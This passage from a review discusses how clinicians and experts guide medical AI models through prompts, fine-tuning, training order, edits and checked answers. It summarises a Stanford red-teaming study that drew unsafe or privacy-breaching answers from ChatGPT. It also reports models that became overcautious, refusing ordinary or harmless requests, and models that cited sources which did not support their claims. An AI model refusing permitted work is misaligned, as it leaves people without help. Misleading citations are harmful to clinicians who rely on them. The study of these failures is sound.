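Louie and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model turn each principle into yes-or-no questions, decide which ones applied and rewrite any reply that failed. Compared with unrevised replies, the revised ones followed the principles better in 35% of comparisons and worse in 5%. The principles still improved the simulated patients, according to the 25 counsellors who each made one patient from a description alone and another with principles as well. They rated the second higher on everything except staying in role, where both did well. In a later study of simulated counselling clients, *CARE-Bench* (2025), two psychology professionals also gave higher ratings when the prompt included expert principles. LEKIA would need a lower failure rate, because a support system that ignores its crisis instructions is much more dangerous than a simulated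 patient who slips out of character.

Corrections can also affect situations the expert never had in mind. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about 159 records of cancer trials and turns corrections into reusable rules. The researchers simulated an expert by giving the system the right answers to 299 questions. On 1,201 other questions, its score (F1, which penalises both missing and wrong values) rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about one class of cancer drugs, its score fell from 100% to 5.9% because it applied a rule it had learned for a related type of question.

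The same could happen with LEKIA's notes. The reward for open-ended questions suits a student who feels left behind, but a reply full of such questions could delay help for someone in immediate danger. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve every learned rule. For a system like LEKIA, the expert should also retest the crisis cases after each new note, even one about ordinary conversation.

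Zhao and Hu's approach also assumes that experts can put their judgement into words. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this outside care with nine experts who had scored business proposals. They edited some of a model's parameters to try to make it reproduce each expert's scores. When they added the expert's written criteria to basic background information, accuracy fell for seven of the nine. The experts had written their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations, and editing parameters is a different method from prompting. Even so, the result supports collecting corrections on real replies as well as asking experts for principles.

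### Guidance in the prompt or in the weights

A prompt is quick to change and works even when the developer has no access to the model's weights. But the longer the prompt, the more likely the model is to miss an instruction. Fine-tuning the weights takes longer, and nobody can find and delete a single expert's mistake in the model afterwards.

Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, compared the two methods using the same expert material. Fifteen research associates with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote more than 1,800 lines of dialogue to encourage people to be more physically active. The team used these scripts to build three chatbots, and added a fourth that ran GPT-4o with only a brief description of the topic and therapy method. Each of 43 people tried all four:

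| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Fit with motivational interviewing, out of 5 | Motivation to change, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script, no language model | 98.8% | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o without the scripts | 12.6% | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the scripts | 70.2% | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o prompted with the scripts | 96.4% | 3.74 | 3.42 |

The prompted version did significantly better than the fine-tuned one on four of eight measures, including both ratings in the table. It also beat GPT-4o without scripts on fit with motivational interviewing. LEKIA's test had no such comparison with an unguided model. But the prompted version had extra help from software that gave it a limited set of next steps from the script at every turn. This control may have contributed as much to the result as the prompting did. The participants were volunteers, mostly under 35, who rated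 the chatbots after a short online session.

Sun and colleagues then tried to reduce the experts' workload with a version that used less than 40% of the scripted content. The experts supplied the topics, the main questions and some advice, and the model wrote the sympathetic reflections in between. In a ten-day study with 21 people, this version was about as effective as the fully scripted one, although a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The division of labour is sensible because a clumsy reflection usually does less harm than bad advice.

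Lin and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared prompting with fine-tuning. For six of the nine experts, fine-tuning reproduced the expert's scores more accurately than putting a few examples in the prompt. It was less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. For one expert, accuracy rose from 30.4% with examples to 45.9% with fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the kind of expertise involved may also explain the difference. Sun and colleagues' experts had written out every step of the conversation, which a prompt can convey. Lin and colleagues' experts were making judgements they could not fully explain, and a model may need training on examples to learn those patterns.

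Developers can also train written principles into a model's weights. In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025; not the ClinAlign team) used Constitutional AI to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mental health conversations. Evaluators gave its answers to 100 questions scores out of 50. The model averaged 13.7 without this training, 18.3 after training on vague principles such as "promoting user well-being", and 24.1 after training on specific ones such as giving evidence-based advice on self-care. Replacing two of the four specific principles with vague ones cut the score to 19.5.

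Specific wording clearly helped, but the trained model was still far from safe. One of its four principles was to include crisis resources such as the American 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, yet it scored only 2.9 out of 10 for providing them. A larger model would probably do better. The researchers adapted the principles from published guidance on language models in mental health, so the experiment doesn't show whether clinicians would have written better ones.

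### Senior experts and repeated fine-tuning

LEKIA avoids disagreement between experts by following only one. *Large Language Model Value Alignment via Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning and Expert-Annotated Supervision*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a scheme that uses several experts and changes the model's weights. The experts rate the model's answers on key dimensions, and senior experts settle conflicting ratings. The developers then fine-tune the model on the agreed ratings and repeat the process, with each round of training building on the last.

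Sending only disputed cases to senior experts saves their time, but there may still be many cases to review. ClinAlign's physicians split on more than 3,000 questions, all of which would have gone to a senior colleague. A senior expert's decision gives the model a clear target where averaging would produce a compromise, but it hides the disagreement among qualified people.

The developers also wanted to know whether repeated fine-tuning made conversations less coherent. They used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that a program can compare meanings. The usual comparison between vectors a and b is

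similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning. This can reveal an off-topic reply, but it is a poor test of safety because "Restart your lithium at the old dose" and "Don't restart your lithium at the old dose" are likely to get similar scores.

The workshop abstract reports better alignment and equal or better coherence, but it doesn't name the model, give any scores, or state how many experts or answers were involved. The scheme is therefore a reasonable proposal with little public evidence, and its results can't be compared with LEKIA's.

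Firmer evidence that training expert judgements into a model's weights can work in practice comes from university teaching. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* describes a model trained with direct preference optimization on teachers' preferences between pieces of feedback. Evaluators consistently preferred its feedback to GPT-4o's, and the team used it in two runs of a course with nearly 300 students each. Coursework feedback is a much safer place to try this than psychological support, because teaching staff can correct a bad comment before it does much harm.

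## Teaching in stages: whether order and pace matter

A developer who fine-tunes a model more than once has to decide what it should learn first. In ordinary fine-tuning, engineers shuffle the examples, so a question about insulin may come after one about grief. In staged exposure, they train on one set of material after another in a chosen order. Clinicians may find this natural, since they learned anatomy before surgery. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) traces the idea of training models on easy examples before hard ones back to Elman in 1993 and Bengio and colleagues in 2009.

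Proposals for staged training often run together three different ideas, which a psychiatrist's training cases can illustrate:

- One theme at a time: the model sees every case about lithium before any case about grief.
- Easy before hard: it sees a patient who missed one dose before a pregnant patient who wants to stop the drug.
- Small steps: each round changes the model only slightly, so the psychiatrist can check it before the next. LEKIA's rounds of correction are small steps too, although they change the prompt and not the parameters.

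A developer can adopt any one of these without the others.

### Why order can change the result

Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous stage left behind. If W₀ is the starting model, D_k is the data for stage k and T is the training procedure, then

W_k = T(W_(k−1), D_k)

Training on D₁ and then D₂ gives T(T(W₀, D₁), D₂). Swapping the datasets gives T(T(W₀, D₂), D₁), which is usually a different model.

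A model with a single parameter shows why. Suppose the parameter is the share of replies that begin with a question, and that it starts at 0. Training on dataset A moves it halfway to 1, and training on dataset B moves it halfway to 0. Training on A and then B raises it to 0.5 and then lowers it to 0.25. Training on B first leaves it at 0, and A then raises it to 0.5, so the model begins replies with a question twice as often after training on the same data in this order.

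Smaller steps narrow the gap, particularly when the developer alternates between the datasets:

| Schedule | A first, B last | B first, A last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, once on each dataset | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A quarter of the way, twice on one dataset and then twice on the other | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| A quarter of the way, alternating for two rounds | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Moving a tenth of the way at each step, over five alternating rounds, gives 0.31 and 0.34. Ordinary shuffled training goes much further in this direction, taking many tiny steps on mixed examples. A developer who makes exposure slower and more mixed therefore ends up close to ordinary training, and has to let later stages partly overwrite earlier ones if the order is to shape the model.

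Real models have billions of parameters, so training on two datasets can change mostly different ones. When it does, order matters less than in this example.

### Forgetting earlier material

Later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, making it far worse at the earlier task. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) describes as an abrupt and severe loss of knowledge. It happens because training on the new examples does not penalise mistakes on the old ones, so it can change any parameter that the earlier task relied on.

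Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, measured how much a small language model forgets. They trained T5-base, which has 222 million parameters, on ten biomedical tasks in sequence, with up to 1,000 examples per task. The tasks included answering questions about research, checking health claims and finding drug interactions in text. The researchers repeated this with eight different orders and tested the model on all ten tasks at the end:

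| Training method | Average accuracy, lowest to highest of the eight orders |
|---|---|
| One task after another | 19–36% |
| One task after another, with a variant of LoRA | 35–48% |
| One task after another, with a few old examples mixed in | 58–64% |
| A small separate add-on for each task, original parameters frozen | 72–73% |
| All ten tasks together | 75–77% |

After plain sequential training, accuracy on the earlier tasks was an average of 32 to 58 percentage points lower than it had been just after the model was trained on each one. The best task order scored nearly twice as high as the worst, but less than half as high as training on all the tasks together. Keeping only five old examples per task recovered much of the loss, but took roughly four to nine times as much computing. LoRA changes few parameters, but that alone did not prevent the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks.

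Larger models may forget less. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, most methods retained more, but the researchers tried only one task order and no larger model. All ten tasks required a label such as "yes" or "no", so the results are of little use for predicting how much of a conversational style a chatbot would forget.

*Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that read medical images also forget, generally losing more of the tasks they learned earlier. In one sequence of five tasks, a method that protects important parameters cut forgetting on one task from 49% to 32%, which is still a large loss. *An Empirical Analysis of Continual Learning for Heterogeneous Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) likewise found that existing remedies reduced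 forgetting but did not eliminate it. The effect of order depended largely on when the model learned to write reports. Chatbots also write free text, so where developers place conversational training in a sequence may matter more than where they place exam questions.

Forgetting is dangerous in care because developers may not notice it. Zeng and colleagues warn of "silent regressions", in which an update improves performance on new material but damages an ability that someone had already checked. A team that adds training on eating disorders should therefore repeat its tests on suicide risk, even if it didn't change the training material on that subject.

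### Medical training on top of safety training

General safety training is an early stage that later training can overwrite. A company building a medical model often starts with one that its original developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested whether medical models are safer than general ones. The study had 72 language models control a simulated robot that helps with care in a patient's room, and gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged that an average of 54.4% of the responses violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

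Fourteen of the models had medical fine-tuning, and the researchers compared each with its general-purpose counterpart. The medical versions violated the principles 3.4 percentage points less often on average, but only seven of the 14 were safer, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). With so few pairs, the test could have missed a modest effect. The results also varied by model:

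- UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts.
- Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe.
- MedGemma was less safe with 4 billion parameters and safer with 27 billion.

Nakao and Takemoto suggest that training on clinical questions rewards a model for doing what the user asks, which may weaken its tendency to refuse. If so, correct medical data could do harm, as deliberately wrong advice did in earlier experiments that made models misaligned. But they did not test this explanation, and some medical models may have had less safety training to lose. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* that the Aloe model based on Qwen2.5-7B was built from the pretrained-only version. If Nakao and Takemoto compared it with Alibaba's finished chat model, the Aloe model could be less safe because it never received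 Alibaba's later safety training, rather than because medical training weakened the effects of that training.

Tanwar and colleagues also found that medical fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal workings almost unchanged. The small changes it does make can still have large effects. When they removed the main changes that fine-tuning had made to a medical version of Llama 3, its average score on medical tests fell from 72% to 25%. In a medical version of Qwen2.5, the score fell only from 80% to 74%.

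### Ordering medical questions

*Evaluating Fine-Tuning Efficiency of Human-Inspired Learning Strategies in Medical Question Answering* (Yang, Bean and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2024) is the fullest comparison of training orders in medicine. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 874 multiple-choice questions from Polish medical licensing exams, using each question once per model in an order they controlled. They then tested the models on other questions from the same exams and on two further sets of medical questions.

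The researchers ranked the training questions by difficulty in two ways. One was the share of exam candidates who had answered wrongly. The other used six language models:

difficulty = 1 − (average probability the six models gave to the correct answer)

The table gives the change in accuracy compared with shuffled questions, in percentage points, averaged over the three tests:

| Order | TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Average |
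|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theme at a time | +0.07 | −0.25 | +0.26 | +0.13 | +0.06 |
| Easy to hard for candidates | −0.61 | +0.34 | +1.11 | −0.66 | +0.05 |
| Easy to hard for models | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Alternating themes | +1.34 | +0.16 | +0.22 | +0.91 | +0.66 |
| Alternating themes, easy to hard for candidates | +0.70 | −0.61 | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Alternating themes, easy to hard for models | +1.27 | +0.27 | +0.45 | +1.35 | +0.84 |

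These effects are small. The 1.81-point gain that Yang and colleagues highlight is the best result for any order on any of the three tests, so it overstates how much staging would help a developer who has to choose an order in advance. TinyLlama's gains mean especially little because its accuracy with shuffled questions was 20.4%, about what it would get by guessing among five options.

Teaching one theme at a time made almost no difference on average, but alternating themes helped all four models a little. This fits the arithmetic above, since alternating gives later themes less chance to overwrite earlier ones. Sorting questions from easy to hard worked better when difficulty was measured on other models rather than on exam candidates. A question that is easy for exam candidates may be hard for a model, and vice versa.

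That weakens the case for having experts plan the sequence. But candidates' error rates measure how hard a question is for people, not what a teacher thinks a learner needs next. The questions also came from a single specialised exam, so they may not have varied enough in difficulty for the order to matter much. In a further test with about 11,400 questions from another exam, sorting the questions from easy to hard, using models' judgements of difficulty, raised Mistral's accuracy by 0.70 points, more than any other order.

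Results from pretraining are similarly modest. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that a small model usually learned faster early in training if it saw easier text first, but its lead shrank or disappeared by the end. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In its own experiments with small models, reversing one helpful order removed much of the accuracy gain, which suggests that the order itself had some effect.

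Some developers nevertheless prefer to keep themes apart. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), which describes a model for medical text and images, argues that shuffling mixes unrelated goals and makes successive training steps pull the parameters in conflicting directions. Its developers used software to sort the material into groups of similar examples and ranked the groups from easy to hard. This argument concerns pretraining on very varied material, so the Oxford results on exam questions do not refute it.

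### Easy languages first

Easy material can also mean languages in which a model already does well. In *CURE-MED*, Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions in 13 languages. They began reinforcement learning with languages that have plenty of training text, such as French and Japanese, then added languages such as Korean and Bengali, and finally languages such as Yoruba and Amharic. They reasoned that starting with languages in which the model often answers correctly would make early rewards more consistent.

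To limit forgetting, they kept 85% of each new mixture from the stage before:

D_i = 0.85 × D_(i−1) + 0.15 × (new languages)

If the first stage contains only the first group of languages, the final stage is about 72% first group, 13% second group and 15% third group. This staging is gentle because the model keeps training on the first group throughout.

With the full *CURE-MED* method, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 38.5% after ordinary single-stage reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two versions also had different fine-tuning beforehand. The *CURE-MED* version already scored 50.0% after fine-tuning, so staged training added only about four points. Physicians, medical students and nursing researchers checked the questions alongside native speakers, but the models' existing performance determined the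 order.

### A course designed by eye specialists

Developers sometimes arrange training by quality, with plentiful rough material first and scarce good material last. In *AutoMedEval* (2025), for example, a model learned to grade medical answers from ChatGPT's evaluations, then from a mixture of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's, and finally from GPT-4's, which were better. A similar plan can save experts' time, because they only need to write the material for the last stage.

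Ophthalmologists designed such a course for RetinaVLM, a model that reads scans of the retina. Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized curricula for training vision-language models in retinal image analysis*, describe how the doctors began by listing the skills needed to manage age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. The model then learned in two parts:

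| | Introduction to the retina | Advanced specialism |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Automatically collected records for 41,926 scans | Detailed reports on 330 scans by two ophthalmologists |
| Questions and answers, written by a language model | 408,545 | 71,165 |
| Main content | Recognising visible signs of disease | Linking signs to disease stage and referral |
| F1 score for disease stage afterwards | 0.33 | 0.63 |

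The doctors' 330 reports made a large difference. RetinaVLM also far outperformed ChatGPT-4o. Two senior ophthalmologists, who did not know who had written each report, judged 18 of RetinaVLM's 28 reports correct, compared with four of ChatGPT-4o's and 25 of those by junior ophthalmologists. RetinaVLM identified 23 of 29 patients who needed urgent treatment.

In a review of staged training, *SurgPace* (2026) credits courses designed by experts with substantial gains in diagnosing disease stage and deciding on referrals. RetinaVLM's results support the value of the experts' material, but they don't show that its order mattered. Holland and colleagues compare the model after the introductory part with the model after both parts, so the later version had more and better data. To isolate the effect of order, they would also have to train a model on the two parts shuffled together. A model trained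 only on the advanced part would show whether the introduction was needed.

### Ten datasets in sequence

Miguel de Guzman looked at how order affects a model's behaviour instead of its exam scores. He fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, on ten datasets in sequence and adjusted all its parameters at each stage. He calls this Reinforcement Learning using Layered Morphology, though it is fine-tuning without rewards or ratings. By "morphology" he means a pattern of language and behaviour that one dataset teaches. The datasets come in this order:

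- Two tell of an AI that turns evil and then reforms.
- One presents chaos as a source of growth.
- Two resolve ethical dilemmas by combining traits he labels feminine and masculine.
- Two have an AI acknowledge its darker side.
- Three contain questions and answers in which an "Aligned AI" refuses harmful or ambiguous requests.

De Guzman reports that one version of the model resisted 68.8% of hostile prompts, while another, trained on the same content in a different order, resisted 52.0%. This 16.8-point difference is far larger than any in the Oxford study. It may reflect forgetting as much as moral development, which he thinks the sequence resembles. If the examples of refusal came last in the stronger version's training and earlier in the weaker one's, later material could have overwritten them in the weaker version.

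This evidence is thin. De Guzman published it himself, and the model is small and old by current standards. The comparison has only one version for each order, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the gap. He acknowledges that he can't attribute particular behaviours to particular datasets without experiments that leave out one dataset at a time (ablations).

De Guzman's results concern the order of training and don't show whether clinical experts should provide the material. He rejects human ratings of a model's answers because the raters' biases would shape its values, but whoever writes or selects the stories shapes the model too. GPT-3.5 generated some of his data and passed on its own biases.

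The training also made the model too cautious. De Guzman compares it to a "grumpy older man" because it sometimes refused or evaded ordinary questions, or recited a description of its role. It also added strange, incoherent text to some otherwise good answers. A model could resist every hostile prompt by refusing all requests, so a resistance score means little without a test on harmless ones.

Nakao and Takemoto ran such a test by rewriting each of their 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one. For the 17 least safe models, they also added reminders to the prompts about behaving responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, but the smaller MedGemma model refused 96.3% of the harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. In a support service, such refusals would leave a distressed person without an answer.

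None of the studies found so far compares slow, expert-led exposure in a care setting with ordinary training on the same material. A fair test would start with one set of cases written by clinicians. Engineers would train several copies of a model on the cases in the clinicians' order, several in the reverse order and several in shuffled order, using the same number of training steps for each. Other clinicians would then rate the copies' replies, including replies to people who were in no danger and only wanted help, without knowing which copy had written them.

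## Corrections by clinicians once a system is in use

Experts who write or arrange training material do most of their work before release. Once a system is in use, clinicians correct it as part of their jobs, so developers can collect far more corrections than they could afford to commission. Editing a draft note is a form of supervision, but it changes the model's later output only if developers use the edit, either by retraining the model on the edited text or by updating its reference material.

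### Learning from edited notes

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes. The clinician corrects the draft before signing it into the patient's record, and the corrected note can also be used as a training example. But clinicians add information the scribe didn't have, such as a test result or a conversation with a nurse, so a model trained on these notes can learn to make up similar details.

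In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimated how often clinicians make edits to a scribe's notes that the scribe's input does not support. The researchers work at Abridge, which makes an ambient scribe, and at two American universities. They analysed the diagnosis and plan section of notes from 30,000 anonymised consultations, drawn from everyday use of a scribe in more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one such edit.

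That figure is approximate. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing unsupported edits, and one of the researchers checked 20 of the flagged notes by hand and confirmed 80% of them, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. Because the check was so small, the data are consistent with anything from about 32% to 54%. The calculation also leaves out unsupported edits that the language model missed. Even 32% would be a serious problem for anyone planning to train on the raw notes.

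Suppose the woman who stopped her lithium visits her psychiatrist and describes what she did. The scribe drafts: "Patient stopped her medication two weeks ago and feels well." The psychiatrist makes three changes:

| Edit | Source of the information | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces "her medication" with "lithium" | The patient said it during the visit | Usable |
| Adds "lithium level undetectable today" | A laboratory result the scribe never received | Unusable |
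| Shortens "Patient" to "Pt" | The psychiatrist's habit | Usable only to adapt the scribe to this psychiatrist |

Training on the word "lithium" teaches the model to keep a detail from the conversation. But the conversation never mentions a blood test, so training on "lithium level undetectable today" can only make the model more likely to add a test result without a source. When another patient says she has stopped lithium, the model may then report a test that nobody did. The invented result would often match her actual lithium level, which makes the error harder to spot. The developer can still learn from this edit that the scribe needs access to laboratory results.

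### Sorting the edits

Jeong and colleagues split each corrected note into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each serve a single purpose. They classify every edit in three ways:

- Clinical or non-clinical. Clinical edits correct an error, add something missing, remove something inessential, make a statement more specific or change how certain it sounds. Non-clinical edits change only the format or style.
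- Grounded or ungrounded. A clinical edit is grounded if the material the model received supports it. An ungrounded edit may well be true.
- Global or personal. Most clinicians would make a global edit, whereas a personal one reflects individual or local preference.

Real edits are confidential, so the researchers built a simulated set that others could study. They took 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of critical-care records. Three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters used the notes from each stay to draft a "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened to the patient. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable.

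GPT-5.5 also classified the edits and reversed the unwanted ones by deleting additions and restoring the original wording. One filter reversed only ungrounded clinical edits, while a stricter one also reversed personal edits.

GPT-5.5's classification of edits as grounded or not matched the clinicians' in 75% to 80% of cases, depending on which model had written the draft. Its classification of edits as global or personal matched theirs in only 13 of 25 cases, about what guessing would achieve. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on just 16 of those 25, so people also find this distinction hard.

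### What training on the edits did

The researchers fine-tuned each model on the edited summaries, with and without filtering. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they also varied the share of ungrounded edits they removed:

| Training data | Details from the clinician's summary that the model included | Model's claims supported by the patient's notes | Accuracy, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
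| No training on edits | 17.4% | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 33.1% | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits removed | 34.0% | 81.1% | 2.4 |
| Three quarters removed | 32.6% | 82.8% | 2.7 |
| All detected ungrounded edits removed | 32.5% | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits nearly doubled the share of important details that the model's summaries included, but a quarter of the summaries' claims had no support in the notes. Removing the ungrounded edits reversed most of this damage with almost no loss of coverage. The steady improvement down the table suggests that even an imperfect filter is worth using.

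After training with the filter, the model's summaries averaged 220 words, up from 109. If the number of claims is proportional to length, a 220-word summary with 12% unsupported claims has more than twice as many for a clinician to find and remove as a 109-word summary with 10%.

Eight nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays without knowing which model had written them. For eight of the ten stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. When a filter removed ungrounded edits from the training data, they judged the trained model's summary at least as well supported as the original's for nine stays. With a stricter filter, the count was six, but ten stays are too few to tell which filter is better.

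Fine-tuning on summaries that clinicians wrote from scratch also made all three models less faithful to the notes. Expert demonstrations therefore carry the same risk whenever the expert has more information about a case than the model will have.

Jeong and colleagues trained only on simulated edits, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on real ones. The simulated edits, made by GPT-5.5, lengthened the Qwen model's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, and few clinicians would triple the length of a note at the end of a shift. Some notes are missing from MIMIC-III, so the filter may have discarded edits that the full record would have supported. Repeating the filtering with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave broadly similar results, so the results are less likely to depend on a quirk of GPT-5.5.

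The filter can also undo a correct deletion. If a psychiatrist removes a drug from the summary because the patient has just said she no longer takes it, the earlier notes still list the drug, so the filter may put it back. This error is acceptable when the text is used to teach a model to follow its sources, but the filtered text must never go into a patient's record.

### Answers checked by experts

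Developers can avoid retraining by storing corrections in a knowledge base, a collection of approved information that the model searches before it answers. A wrong entry is then easy to find and delete.

CataractBot is a WhatsApp chatbot at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, followed it for 24 weeks, during which 318 patients and relatives sent it 1,992 messages about cataract surgery. Five doctors checked its medical answers, and two patient coordinators checked its answers about matters such as appointments and insurance.

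The chatbot replies in about nine seconds, using only the hospital's knowledge base, and marks the answer as unverified. The patient's surgeon receives the question and answer and is asked whether the answer is accurate and complete. If the surgeon presses "yes", the patient gets a message confirming the answer. If the surgeon presses "no" and types a correction, the chatbot writes a new answer that includes it. If the surgeon doesn't respond within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. A senior surgeon later decides which answers to add to the knowledge base. During the study, this surgeon edited about half of the chosen answers before adding them, usually to include more information.

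Experts took an average of 160 minutes to check an answer. Most of that was presumably waiting time, since they typically sent a correction within two minutes of rejecting an answer. In the meantime, a patient could act on the unverified answer. *CataractBot* (2024), the paper on the developers' earlier pilot, reports that they chose cataract surgery partly because it is routine and usually successful, which made it a low-stakes place to start. A 160-minute delay would be unacceptable for a patient describing suicidal thoughts.

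The share of answers that experts approved rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that the experts' workload fell, but they did not measure how long the experts spent. Experts probably wrote fewer corrections because they approved more answers, but they still had to read every answer, and the senior surgeon took on the extra job of maintaining the knowledge base. The study had no comparison group, so easier questions or more lenient checking could also explain part of the rise in approvals.

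Correcting the chatbot's answers could not reduce the experts' work on questions that apply to only one patient. When a patient asks what time her operation will start, for example, the answer doesn't help anyone else, so correcting it doesn't improve the knowledge base. Many of these questions came the day before surgery, and experts left about 25% of all logistical questions unchecked, compared with about 1% of medical ones. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest connecting the chatbot to the hospital's patient records, which would raise privacy concerns.

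Corrections also contradicted each other. One doctor approved the answer that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions went into the knowledge base, so the chatbot's answer varied between "10 days", "2 weeks" and "10–14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to their own preference. In Jeong and colleagues' terms, these were personal edits that the hospital had stored as global ones. Somebody has to check each new entry against the existing ones and settle any conflict before adding it.

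Doctors are not always available to check a system's answers. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes ASHABot, an assistant for health workers that sends questions its knowledge base doesn't cover to local experts over WhatsApp. These experts are not trained doctors and may have gaps in their knowledge, so the system asks several of them to guard against individual mistakes. It can still miss a mistake they all make.

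### Clinicians who try to make the model fail

Corrections from everyday use cover only the situations that happen to arise. Red teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system behave badly. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students and technical professionals at Stanford University. Each team included at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. They wrote 376 difficult prompts of the kind a clinician might realistically use at work.

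Medical students reviewed answers from four versions of ChatGPT. Two students assessed each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached privacy. About half of these contained factual errors.

| Version | Inappropriate answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (late 2023) | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 (late 2023) | 16.5% |
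| GPT-4 with internet access (late 2023) | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o (September 2024) | 20.4% |

GPT-4o did slightly worse than the older GPT-4, but the gap of 15 answers could easily be due to chance. Of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled well, 81 led to an inappropriate answer from at least one newer version, so a hospital cannot assume that an upgrade preserves everything that worked before. The newer versions were not necessarily worse overall, since each prompt had three chances to fail.

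All four models are now at least two years old, so the 20.1% figure is weak evidence about current ones. Newer models did better in Transluce's 2026 tests, but those tests covered conversations about delusions and suicide, not clinical tasks. Chang and colleagues published their prompts, so developers can rerun the prompts on each new version.

The participants' clinical experience helped them find failures that a direct question would miss. The models answered no when asked whether it is acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place. But GPT-4 wrote a letter telling a patient he had brain cancer, even though the user said it would be left in the lobby of his workplace. In another case, a model stated that a patient had never been pregnant even though her notes listed a caesarean section.

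Many of the errors took a long time to verify. ChatGPT sometimes cited a real article with the correct authors, journal and year, but the article did not support the claim. A busy clinician who checks only that the reference exists would accept the claim.

### How well clinicians catch errors

Corrections can improve a model only if clinicians notice what is wrong. People tend to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a registered plan for a randomised trial of this effect in physicians using ChatGPT.

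*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six fictitious cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers offered one group error-free advice and inserted serious errors into the other group's. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

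The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect help that the other group missed. The trial cannot show whether flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. It does show that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect them.

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and their error rate was high, so these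 figures don't predict how often a doctor would miss an error in a drafted note.

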